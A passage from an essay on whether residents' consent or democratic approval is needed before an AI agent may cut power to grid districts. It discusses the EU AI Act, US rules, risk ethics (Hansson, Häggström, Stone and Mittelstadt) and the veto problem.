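| Check beforehand | A national authority approves the test plan, and 30 days' silence counts as approval where national law allows | The provider assesses its own system |
| Agreement | Informed consent from each subject | None required |
| Leaving | A subject can withdraw at any time without giving a reason | No right to withdraw |
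| Length | Six months, with a possible extension of six more | No limit |

On paper, the Act requires more consent for a trial than for full deployment. For example, a benefits claimant could refuse to take part in a six-month test of an AI system that assesses claims, but would only receive a notice if the benefits office adopted the same system permanently.

One defence of requiring consent for trials but not for deployment is that a trial exposes people to a system nobody has finished checking, partly to gather data. Medical research is similar. But doctors also ask patients before giving them an approved drug, so the comparison doesn't explain why consent should no longer be needed after the trial. The check that replaces consent here is the provider's assessment of its own product, though the Commission can later require an outside assessor for this category.

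Whether a trial of the electricity agent needs residents' consent depends on who counts as a subject. The Act defines a subject as a natural person who participates in the test. If that includes everyone whose power the agent might cut, a trial on a live grid would need consent from 2 million people, any of whom could withdraw the next day, and no operator would attempt it. The provider could instead skip the trial, assess the agent internally and put it on the market, which would leave residents less protected than if the Act had not required consent at all.

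The narrower reading is that participants are the people who knowingly take part, such as the control-room staff. The July amendment gives this some support. It lets member states allow similar trials of AI in products such as motor vehicles, again with the subjects' informed consent. Lawmakers can hardly have meant that a test car needs the agreement of every pedestrian it might hit. On this reading, the supposed paradox disappears because residents have no right to refuse at either stage.

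The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the wider one would make trials of shared infrastructure almost impossible. An operator could also avoid the problem by running the agent alongside its staff for some months without letting it act, and comparing its choices with theirs. Such a test can't cause an outage, but it doesn't show how the grid responds when the agent takes control.

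Elsewhere, the same amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Individual consent is workable there because one person can refuse without making anyone else less safe.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and the main federal rules cover the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI that serves safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as electrical grids is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems and assess their impact before using them.

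The memorandum also tells agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, and to take it into account. This is a fairly weak form of consultation, because the agency decides when it is appropriate and nobody outside can veto the result. The 2024 memorandum it replaced went further for some decisions about individuals, telling agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The 2025 list of minimum practices omits this provision.

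The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, has to follow rules of this kind, but the privately owned utilities that serve most American households don't.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The deployer must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, but may do so after deployment. The Act does not require the deployer to notify customers, consult them or get their agreement.

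California considered a stricter rule in the same year. Senate Bill 833, which did not become law, would have required state bodies in charge of critical infrastructure to have trained staff review and approve an AI system's proposed actions before they took effect. It would not have required the public's approval.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies about the companies' internal controls and outside audits. It does not require grid operators to tell their customers anything.

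### Hearings, comment periods and reliability standards

American utilities already work under public procedures much older than AI. A state commission typically sets the prices a privately owned utility may charge. When the utility wants to raise them, the commission announces the case and holds hearings, where consumer advocates can question the company's witnesses. A new power station or transmission line often needs a permit, with separate hearings.

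When a commission or federal agency makes a general rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites written comments. Reliability standards for the high-voltage grid follow a similar process. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts them, takes comments and puts them to a vote of its stakeholders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. NERC reserves a segment of the vote for small electricity users, though probably very few households have heard of it.

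A change of control software normally triggers none of these procedures, because the utility already owns the equipment and has the authority to operate it. The software may come up as an expense in the next price case, but the commission will then ask whether the company spent the money sensibly. By that time the software may have been running for two years. The commission can open an inquiry earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint, if it knows about the change.

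NERC's standards require utilities to authorise, test and document changes to their most sensitive computer systems, and auditors can check the records. People who work at the real-time control desks need a NERC certificate. These are decent safeguards, but they operate inside the industry.

Automatic relays already disconnect whole areas within seconds, without human approval, when the grid's frequency falls too far. Regulators accepted this decades ago without requiring each household's consent. A relay follows a fixed setting that an engineer chose and a regulator can read, whereas an AI agent weighs many conditions at once and may choose a district that no one expected. An operator could argue that the agent only does the relay's job better, and existing approval for relays does cover automatic disconnection in general, but it is much less clear that it covers letting an agent choose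 which district to disconnect.

### The invented operator in Europe and in Montana

Suppose the electricity operator from the invented example is a private company in an EU member state, and it installs a newly designed agent in January 2028. The agent is meant to prevent a blackout, so it is very probably a high-risk safety component. The provider carries out its own assessment and enters the agent in the national register. The operator informs its control-room workers and assigns trained people to oversee the agent. Their oversight must be effective, but they don't have to approve each cut, so the agent can still act alone.

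The operator does not write a fundamental-rights assessment. Its lawyers then consider whether disconnecting a district is a decision "related to natural persons". If they conclude that it isn't, the operator deploys the agent without informing the residents.

Afterwards the operator has to keep the agent's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend the agent and inform the authorities. It must also tell the provider and the authorities, but not residents, about serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A substantial modification of the agent requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned from the start do not, even if the agent keeps learning and behaves differently two years later. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a large company that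 breaches a deployer's duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The sequence is shorter in Montana, though the operator would have to be smaller because the state has only about 1.1 million people. The company decides to install the agent and does not have to file anything under the Right to Compute Act before it starts. It follows NERC's rules on changing sensitive software. The company writes a risk-management policy once the agent is running. If it later asks the state's Public Service Commission for higher prices, there is a hearing, and the Montana Consumer Counsel, an office that represents customers, can challenge the cost.

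Montana's constitution also entitles the public to a reasonable opportunity to participate in the work of government agencies before they make final decisions. This requirement applies to agencies such as the commission, but the company decides whether to install the agent. Many rural Montanans buy their power from cooperatives, whose members elect the board. Those members could vote out directors who gave an agent emergency control, but only if they knew about the decision.

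So the operator in Europe has more to do before it starts, but neither operator has to ask the residents, and it isn't clear that either has to tell them. Both could point out that elected legislators wrote the rules they followed. Complying with those rules doesn't by itself settle the moral question of whether the operators' power is legitimate.

### Secrecy for security reasons

The best argument for keeping residents uninformed is that attackers could use the information in public notices. If an operator publishes which measurements cause the agent to disconnect a district, somebody can try to falsify those measurements. Attackers could also use the names and versions of its software to work out which flaws to look for. For this reason, American federal law protects certain sensitive information about the electricity system from disclosure. Article 49 of the AI Act probably treats infrastructure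 separately for a similar reason.

This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but much of what residents would want to know isn't technical and wouldn't help anyone falsify a measurement. An operator could announce that it uses an AI agent in emergencies and that the agent can cut off districts without a person's approval. It could describe in general terms how it ranks districts, name the people responsible, and explain how a household with medical equipment can ask for protection. After each cut, it could publish how long the cut lasted and whether the agent had made a mistake.

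Utilities already publish fairly similar information. Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, prints a rotating-outage block on customers' bills so that they can tell when planned emergency power cuts would reach them. The company evidently thinks the benefit of helping households prepare outweighs the risk of informing an attacker.

The ranking rule is the hardest item to classify. An exact version might show an attacker how to cut power to a chosen neighbourhood, while a vague one might hide that the same suburb always loses power first. An operator could give the full rule to a regulator, or to a small group of residents under a duty of confidentiality, and publish a summary that they have checked. Other residents would have to trust those who checked it, but would at least know that the agent existed and could object to it.

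## The case for individual consent to risk, and the veto problem

Even where the law lets an operator install an AI agent without asking anybody, the residents may have a moral right to be asked. The most direct argument for such a right is about risk:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their agreement.
2. An operator that lets an AI agent act on critical infrastructure exposes the people who depend on it to a serious risk.
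3. So the operator may not do this without their agreement.

Here, "their agreement" means each person's agreement, not a decision by a majority or a parliament. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

In support of premise 1, Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts, Beth has wronged Adam even though he is unhurt. If so, an operator can't defend its AI agent just by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Consent also seems to change what an act is. MacLean's *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2012) points out that it separates life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon, and employment from servitude.

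Premise 2 is probably true of some residents and false of others, because the agent may lower the total risk while raising it for some people. Suppose it halves the chance of a large blackout but makes a one-hour outage in the riverside district more likely. Most residents are then safer, but someone in that district who uses a breathing machine at home may be in more danger.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting the people concerned by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. In the invented example, the operator decides and benefits. The resident with the breathing machine bears the risk and gets some of the benefit, but has no part in the decision.

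### From medical research to whole populations

Premise 1 is most familiar from medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential to research on human beings. American rules became stricter after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for four decades without properly treating them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement lets one patient or research participant, usually not an expert, veto what many expert physicians want to do.

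Some philosophers of technology think that engineers experiment on people too. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, discusses a 1983 textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who described engineering as social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the test of whether it is acceptable. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. His definition covers a new kind of wearable computer but not a new bridge of a known design. Laboratory tests help, but some effects appear only once the technology is in use, and by then society may depend on it too heavily to change it easily.

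An agent that cuts off power to districts would be experimental in this sense when the first operator installed it, but it might not be after ten years on fifty grids. If people must be asked because the agent is an experiment, that duty weakens as operators gain experience. It doesn't weaken if the reason for asking is that the agent puts people at risk, since even a thoroughly understood agent can do that. The automatic relays on today's grids, for instance, stopped being experimental long ago but still expose people to risk.

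Linnet Taylor applies the idea to AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), arguing that generative AI is an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal way to consider harm beforehand. Her other examples include trials of biometric payment systems in refugee camps, where people cannot easily refuse. She also objects that current regulation often makes individuals responsible for AI safety, even though they are the subjects of the experiment. The experimental agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal fits her description almost literally.

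The medical analogy has limits. A researcher can recruit only people who agree and leave everyone else alone, which a grid operator can't do. Medical research also doesn't rest on consent alone. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, describe committees that weigh a study's risks and benefits as well as checking that participants give informed consent, although people dispute how far committees should do the weighing. So the analogy supports an independent review of the agent at least as well as it supports asking every resident for consent. No institution has formally tested van de Poel's idea of treating new technologies as continuing social experiments, according to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press.

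The argument has the highest stakes when it concerns AI that might kill everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5, had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks he was risking.

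OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed, but that doesn't refute Häggström's argument, just as Adam's safe walk home doesn't excuse Beth. Readers who think the risk was close to zero will still find his argument unconvincing. Although he starts with the example of a taxi, Häggström thinks informed consent is poorly suited to engineering on this scale. He asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which is a weaker requirement than giving all eight billion people a veto.

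### Informed and voluntary consent

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, examine the conditions consent must meet to make an automated decision system legitimate. They consider systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as school admissions or pretrial detention. A benefits agent is clearly such a system. A grid agent makes decisions about electricity lines, but it still involves power as they define it, the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests.

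Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who holds a power from how that person uses it and for what ends. You might care about your friend and be a much better investor than she is, and still have no right to run her bank account. They allow that good results can sometimes justify using a power that nobody had a right to hold, but think a moral complaint remains.

They also assume that a power which is already legitimate needs no fresh justification, but that a new relation of power does. A relation is new if somebody new holds the power or if its holder can now do something different. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state.

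This helps with the question of why the agent in the invented example should need the residents' consent if the control-room staff did not. The operator might reply that it has held the power to cut off districts for decades and is only changing its tools. On Stone and Mittelstadt's account, the agent's developer now helps determine which district loses power, and nobody gave the developer that role. But a company that designs relays also has some influence of this kind. The account needs a way to tell a new relation from an ordinary purchase, and how much choice the supplier's product leaves the operator seems a reasonable place to look.

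Stone and Mittelstadt say that consent creates legitimacy only if it is informed and voluntary. People often don't know that an automated system is making decisions about them, so they can't consent to it. A developer may also keep the system's workings secret for commercial reasons. Even full disclosure might not be enough, because a model can combine millions of features in ways that experts struggle to explain. They add that people arguably need to know about the training data and how the model fits into the rest of the operator's service.

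Requiring residents to understand how an AI agent works may set the standard for consent too high. Patients consent to drugs without understanding the chemistry, because a doctor can tell them how often the drug works and what the side effects are. A resident could agree to the agent on similar terms if the operator could say how often it would cut off a district by mistake, and for how long. The operator of a new agent may not know this. Van de Poel argues, against Martin and Schinzinger, that the information a rational person would need sometimes doesn't exist yet. Better explanations of the model would not provide it, but a long trial in which the agent only recommends actions might provide some of it.

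Lack of choice is the more serious obstacle. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways it arises: only one provider may offer the service, as with a criminal court; every provider may use an automated system; or the alternative may be impractical, such as a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away to attend. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so if consent were the only source of legitimacy, they would be subject to illegitimate systems more often than others.

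Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-risk or less consequential systems, because people can reasonably do without a service only when it isn't very important. That seems right for a power grid, but too strong as a general rule. Surgery can be a matter of life and death, and it rests on consent. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, which the operator can sometimes supply. A benefits office that offered each claimant a human caseworker, with the same payments and without a longer wait, could get real consent to an AI assessment even though the claimant's whole income depended on the result. If the human route took six months longer, claimants wouldn't have a real choice.

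Where consent isn't available, Stone and Mittelstadt consider two replacements. One is the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and that people should defend those essentials with reasons all citizens can share. Stone and Mittelstadt think this works for broad principles but can't settle the details. For example, courts that use a tool to predict reoffending will jail some people who would not have reoffended and release some who do. Reasonable people disagree about how to trade one error against the other, and no shared principle resolves the disagreement.

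Public reason could rule out the grid agent choosing districts by religion, but it probably couldn't settle the choice between a district with a large factory and one with many elderly residents. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of the basic structure of society and for groups whose members already share most of the relevant beliefs. A national grid may be important enough for the first exception, but the ranking of districts would still be a matter of detail.

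Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, because it gives people equal influence even when they will never agree. Voters don't have to settle technical questions. A legislature can authorise insurers and set limits on them without calculating premiums, and it could do the same for automated systems. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt regard legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect procedure can still confer some.

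### Two million vetoes

Suppose the operator asks all 2 million customers despite these difficulties, and each refuses independently with the same small probability, p. Each customer agrees with probability 1 − p, so the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)^2,000,000. This is very close to e^(−2,000,000p), where e is about 2.718.

| Chance that a given customer refuses | Expected refusals | Chance that nobody refuses |
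|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | e^(−0.2), or 82% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | e^(−2), or 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | e^(−200), or about 1 in 10^87 |

The operator would have an even chance of unanimous agreement only if each customer had at most about a 1 in 2.9 million chance of refusing. No proposal is that popular, and more than one customer in 10,000 would probably refuse by mistake.

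Real customers don't decide independently, and this can help the operator. Suppose relatives and neighbours follow each other's lead, so that customers decide in blocs of 100, and each bloc has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing. There are then only 20,000 decisions, and the chance that everyone consents rises back to 14 per cent. But people who talk to each other can spread objections as easily as agreement, and 1 in 10,000 is still a very low rate of refusal.

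The calculation is also too favourable to the operator because it assumes that everyone answers. If each person's own agreement is necessary, failing to reply has the same effect as refusing. Some of the people at risk aren't customers, such as children, hospital patients and tourists in lifts, and the new residents who arrive every week would also have vetoes. Van de Poel mentions the difficulty of identifying everyone a technology might affect. Even a customer who has no objection to the agent could refuse until the operator pays, and so could anyone else with a veto.

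Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows that the problem extends well beyond electricity. If actual consent is the rule, you can forbid me to drive in your town, and I can forbid you to heat your house with coal. Everyone can block everyone else, which results in "a society of stalemates". MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thinks consent is the most promising way to justify central decisions about risk, but accepts that nobody can get actual consent from large numbers of people. Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid this difficulty by letting a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may be too strict, while a majority decision may no longer be informed consent.

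A strict right not to be put at risk seems to forbid nearly everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that strict rules against doing harm lead to a similar conclusion, which they call absurd. Ordinary actions have large and unforeseeable long-run effects, so these rules imply that people should do as little as possible.

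One way to avoid the veto problem is to apply the right only above some threshold of risk, as Premise 1 already does by specifying "serious" risk. But Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, pointed out that traditional theories of rights have no natural place for a threshold, since stealing a penny violates someone's rights just as stealing a fortune does. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that, without an adequate account of where the threshold lies, the problem seems fatal to a right against risk.

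Population size is also a problem for any threshold. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If the agent exposed each of the district's 2 million residents to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths would be 20, which would be a disaster for the district even though each resident could sensibly ignore the risk.

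A threshold could still have a narrower use. Perhaps only the 3,000 households with medical equipment face a serious risk from a one-hour power cut. The operator could write to each of them, offer a backup battery and ask what else they need. If 30 still objected, it could find them a safer arrangement or exempt their lines from emergency cuts, which would leave other people somewhat worse off. This would be practical and much closer to real consent than a form sent to 2 million people.

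### The risk of keeping the old system

A refusal leaves the residents with the old system, which has risks of its own that they never individually accepted. Suppose that under human control a blackout cuts off all 2 million customers for a day once every 20 years. That averages 2.4 million customer-hours without power per year. With the agent, such a blackout happens once every 50 years, but twice a year the agent wrongly cuts off a district of 20,000 customers for an hour. The yearly average is then 960,000 customer-hours from blackouts and 40,000 from mistakes, or 1 million in total.

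With these invented figures, a single refusal would add an average of 1.4 million hours without power per year for the other customers. The person who refused would expose them to a serious risk without their agreement, which premise 1 forbids. If the premise applies to every option, it forbids both the agent and the staff, and the operator would have to shut down the grid, which would be far more dangerous than either.

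A defender of individual consent could answer that the operator *does* something when it installs the agent, whereas it only allows the old risks to continue. This distinction matters somewhat for a stranger who has no duty to help, but very little for an operator that runs the grid every day and whose staff cut power to the districts. If the operator keeps its staff in charge, it is also deciding whom to put at risk.

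There are better reasons for treating the old system differently. People have had years to adapt to it, for example by buying a generator after the last long outage, and engineers know how it fails. Its figure of one blackout every 20 years comes from experience, while the 50-year figure for the agent can only be an estimate, and may come from a company that wants to sell the agent. Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small, which seems a fair demand here too. The estimates for the agent should therefore have to be better than the old record by a good margin, and somebody other than the seller should check them.

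People have made the same reply about far larger risks. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes human extinction, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might help. Häggström thinks the current risk is much higher, and he warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

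An operator could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If each monthly update to the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, every update might look acceptable, yet the chance of at least one such fault over ten years would be about 11 per cent. The operator therefore has to compare the agent with the old system over the whole period it expects to use the agent.

The consent argument as first stated fails, at least for shared infrastructure, because not deploying also carries risk. That doesn't entitle the operator to impose whichever risk it prefers. Even if every option exposes somebody, the residents still have an interest in who chooses, and the saving of 1.4 million hours is an average that doesn't show how the hours are distributed among different people.

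### Agreement through use

An operator might say its customers have already agreed by continuing to use electricity after it announced the agent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws.

David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. He argued that saying such a man consents by staying is like saying that someone carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Electricity customers are in a milder version of this position, because they could disconnect only with great hardship.

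The operator could make its customers' silence more meaningful by giving them a clear notice and an easy way to object. But it would then have to decide what to do about the people who object, which was the original difficulty.

Consent through use is disputed even for services that people can leave. In 2012 Facebook altered the posts that nearly 700,000 users saw, to test whether the emotional tone affected what they wrote. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes the debate that followed, which was partly about whether accepting the terms of service amounted to informed consent to an experiment. Those users had at least accepted terms, and closing an account is much easier than living without electricity.

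Continued use also becomes weaker evidence of consent as a system gets older. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people grow reluctant to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life. If an operator pointed to a lack of complaints after five years, that lack might reflect habit.

### What reasonable residents would agree to

When an unconscious patient needs an operation, doctors may ask what the patient would want. Perhaps the operator could likewise ask what reasonable residents would accept. MacLean turns to this kind of hypothetical consent because actual consent cannot be obtained. He describes three models of consent, and each is better able to justify central decisions than the one before it but is also more controversial.

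Hansson objects that reasonable people use different rules for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose that under the old system every household loses power for 10 hours a year. With the agent, 9,999 households in 10,000 lose it for one hour and the other loses it for 100, so the average falls from 10 hours to about one. A resident who wants the lowest average will choose the agent, but one who wants to avoid the worst outcome will keep the old system. Rawls favoured something like the cautious rule for choosing the basic principles of a society, while the economist John Harsanyi argued for the average. If even they disagreed, the operator can't assume that every reasonable resident would make the same choice.

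The operator could stipulate that reasonable people care about averages. But then, as Hansson notes, the decision rule provides the justification and the imagined agreement adds nothing to it.

People also disagree about whether a risk should be justified by the odds beforehand or by what happens afterward. Before the operator installs the agent, each household faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of the long outage, and the operator can tell every one of them that the agent is a good bet. If there are a million households, then after a year about 100 of them will have spent 100 hours in the dark, and they may deserve a justification that takes account of what happened to them. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging from this later standpoint as "a live option", while acknowledging that it seems to prohibit many socially valuable activities that most people find acceptable.

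The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the more basic objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors have to guess what an unconscious patient would want because the patient can't answer, but the operator could ask the residents. Guessing still has some value, because people care that decisions about them fit their deepest commitments, and an operator that thinks hard about what residents would want may achieve this. But residents may also care about having the final say, which even a correct guess doesn't give them.

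### Compensation

If the operator can't get agreement beforehand, it might promise to pay for any damage afterwards. Endörfer sees compensation as a likely compromise for highly beneficial activities, since banning them would sacrifice very large benefits and allowing them without conditions would leave the victims to bear the harm. This seems sensible for spoiled food and lost wages. An operator that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them.

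But money can't repair every harm. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm on a larger scale than anyone could realistically repair. An operator with A$50 million in reserve could compensate a district for an evening without power, but not a city for a week without it. And no payment can make up for the death of someone whose breathing machine stopped.

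Compensation also depends on knowing who the victims are. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. It causes about five extra cases, but nobody can tell which they are, or even detect the increase among the ordinary variation. Power cuts during a heatwave could create a similar problem. Some of the frail people who died would have died that week anyway, and a family could rarely prove that their relative was not one of them. The operator would therefore pay for spoiled frozen food but not for many of the deaths.

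If a regulator lets the operator recover its payments through higher prices, the residents as a group compensate themselves. And even if the operator pays generously, the residents still haven't consented, just as you haven't agreed to sell your car if someone takes it without asking and then sends you a cheque for its value, though you may be no poorer.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when it can be overridden. He doesn't accept that a larger total benefit is enough to override it. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each. Releasing the gas would cause ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 from sending the repairman. Yet Hansson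 thinks a rational person might refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly the whole burden on one man.

At the other extreme, he considers a rule that nobody may be exposed to a risk unless she gets a greater benefit from that same risk. This would ban most driving, since a stranger's journey does nothing for you. He therefore lets people trade risks, so that you accept the risk from my driving and I accept the risk from yours. Then he allows trades between different kinds of risk, which can include someone who lives near one factory and buys the products of another. That still permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be alone. His final rule therefore requires that a risk be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

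Under this rule, the electricity agent would probably pass if it rotated emergency cuts among all the city's districts and so spared them all further blackouts. An agent that always cut off the same poor suburb would fail, even if it left that suburb slightly better off than the old system did, because the suburb would get less than its fair share of the benefits. No single resident can stop the agent, but the operator owes each of them a reason why *she* in particular should bear the risk. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) also tries to avoid paralysis without giving up rights, by counting the rights of people who impose risks as well as those of people exposed to them.

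Hansson's way around the veto seems the most promising, because it protects individuals and still lets a city have electricity. He calls the proposal preliminary, and much depends on what counts as "equitable". Taking turns at outages would treat everyone alike, but it would also cut off the hospital. If the agent spares the hospital, the neighbours on the same line keep their power too, and people across the river who still face outages may reasonably ask for lower bills in return. They could also disagree about whether past outages should count, or whether a district with many elderly people should get extra protection.

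The operator could settle these questions itself, and might do so conscientiously, but it would be judging the fairness of a system from which it profits. The residents aren't neutral either, because each of them is a party to the exchange. Someone still has to decide what counts as a fair share, and that decision will bind the people who disagree with it.

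## Whether democratic approval can take the place of consent

Residents could vote on whether to allow the agent to act, even if none of them can have a veto. But a vote lets the operator go ahead over the objections of those who are outvoted, which individual consent would have prevented. Anyone who proposes democratic approval as a substitute for consent has to explain what it gives those residents.

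### What the losing side gets

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that much of what people resent about being governed is being subordinate to someone else, whose decisions they must put up with and can't influence on equal terms. Giving everyone an equal say removes that grievance, even when people disagree. A resident who votes against the agent and loses still had the same vote as each neighbour who outvoted her. If the operator's board decides alone, a dozen people make the decision and she has no say in it.

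Kolodny is concerned with relations between people, and the agent isn't a person. The residents' complaint is therefore about the operator's managers and, to some extent, the developer's engineers, who determine how the agent chooses districts. Kolodny also thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable when people can easily leave it, which electricity customers cannot do.

The resident with the breathing machine can object that other people put her in danger without her agreement, and that they could do so because they had power over her. A fair vote addresses only the objection about power, by giving her an equal say. Someone who cares only about the danger will find democratic approval a poor substitute for consent. But no operator can get 2 million people to agree to a danger, whereas institutions can change how much say each of them has.

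People presumably want their reasons to affect the result, so equality isn't quite enough by itself. A coin toss also gives everyone equal influence, because no one has any. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that listening to the people whose lives a system affects is part of treating them as equals, whether or not it improves the system. They contrast this with arguments based on good outcomes, which leave democracy "up for debate" whenever another method gets better results.

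Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether affected people or experts in ethics should decide which values AI systems follow. They similarly distinguish the claim that democratic methods produce better outcomes from the claim that they prevent illegitimate authority or coercion. Both claims apply to the power grid, but to different parts of the decision. Engineers know far more than voters about whether an agent can stop a chain of line failures, but they have no special knowledge of whether a factory or a care home should lose power first.

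Seth Lazar thinks that power over others needs defending against objections based on freedom, equality and collective self-determination. He asks who holds the power, how they use it and for what ends. A vote mainly addresses who holds it. Even if a legislature authorised the operator to use the agent, the operator could still run it carelessly or set it to protect the most profitable customers.

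According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Lazar also argues that the people who design and run such systems owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over them is legitimate. Voters need such an explanation as much as people giving informed consent do.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the case for wider participation is weak, and that it would duplicate existing governance, use too many resources, be morally short-sighted, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt these calls.

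Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain the first objection in more detail. Participation takes money and time and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. That justification could be coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in shared systems of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. It coerces people only in sectors that were already coercive, such as the courts, and the pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures.

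This argument would help the operator, because the grid already had pervasive effects and depended on cooperation before anyone thought of using the AI agent.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because people in modern societies can no longer avoid it in medicine, finance or the courts. That is a very broad use of "coerce", since nobody can avoid traffic engineering either, and few people would say it coerces them. Their other reply, which is stronger, is that you can't blame the social structure for the effects and treat the software as neutral, because designers build values into it. In the invented example, someone has to decide how heavily the agent weighs an hour without power in a factory against an hour without power in a suburb, and that decision affects who loses power.

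The objection about duplication matters most for the operator. It holds that the public may already have had its say, since legislatures pass laws and regulators apply them. Wielinga and Buijsman partly agree. They see no need in principle for a further decision if a democratically legitimate law explicitly allows or forbids something. But they think a further democratic decision is necessary where no law specifically allows a practice that would dominate people. In their example, passing a law that requires generative AI to watermark its output wouldn't mean that the public had also agreed to let companies replace translators with AI, as long as the translations were watermarked.

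The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It regulates how providers check a grid agent and how operators oversee it, but doesn't address whether an agent should decide which district loses power. Wielinga and Buijsman add that even an explicit law may not be enough if legislators gave too little thought to the groups it affects.

Himmelreich's point that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part is harder to dismiss. An evening meeting about emergency power cuts will attract retired engineers and people who work for the operator, and someone on a ventilator may be unable to come. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. They also suggest focusing public participation on whether and how to use a system, which takes less work than helping to design it. They accept that officials will have to find other ways to learn about the needs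 of people who are too ill to take part.

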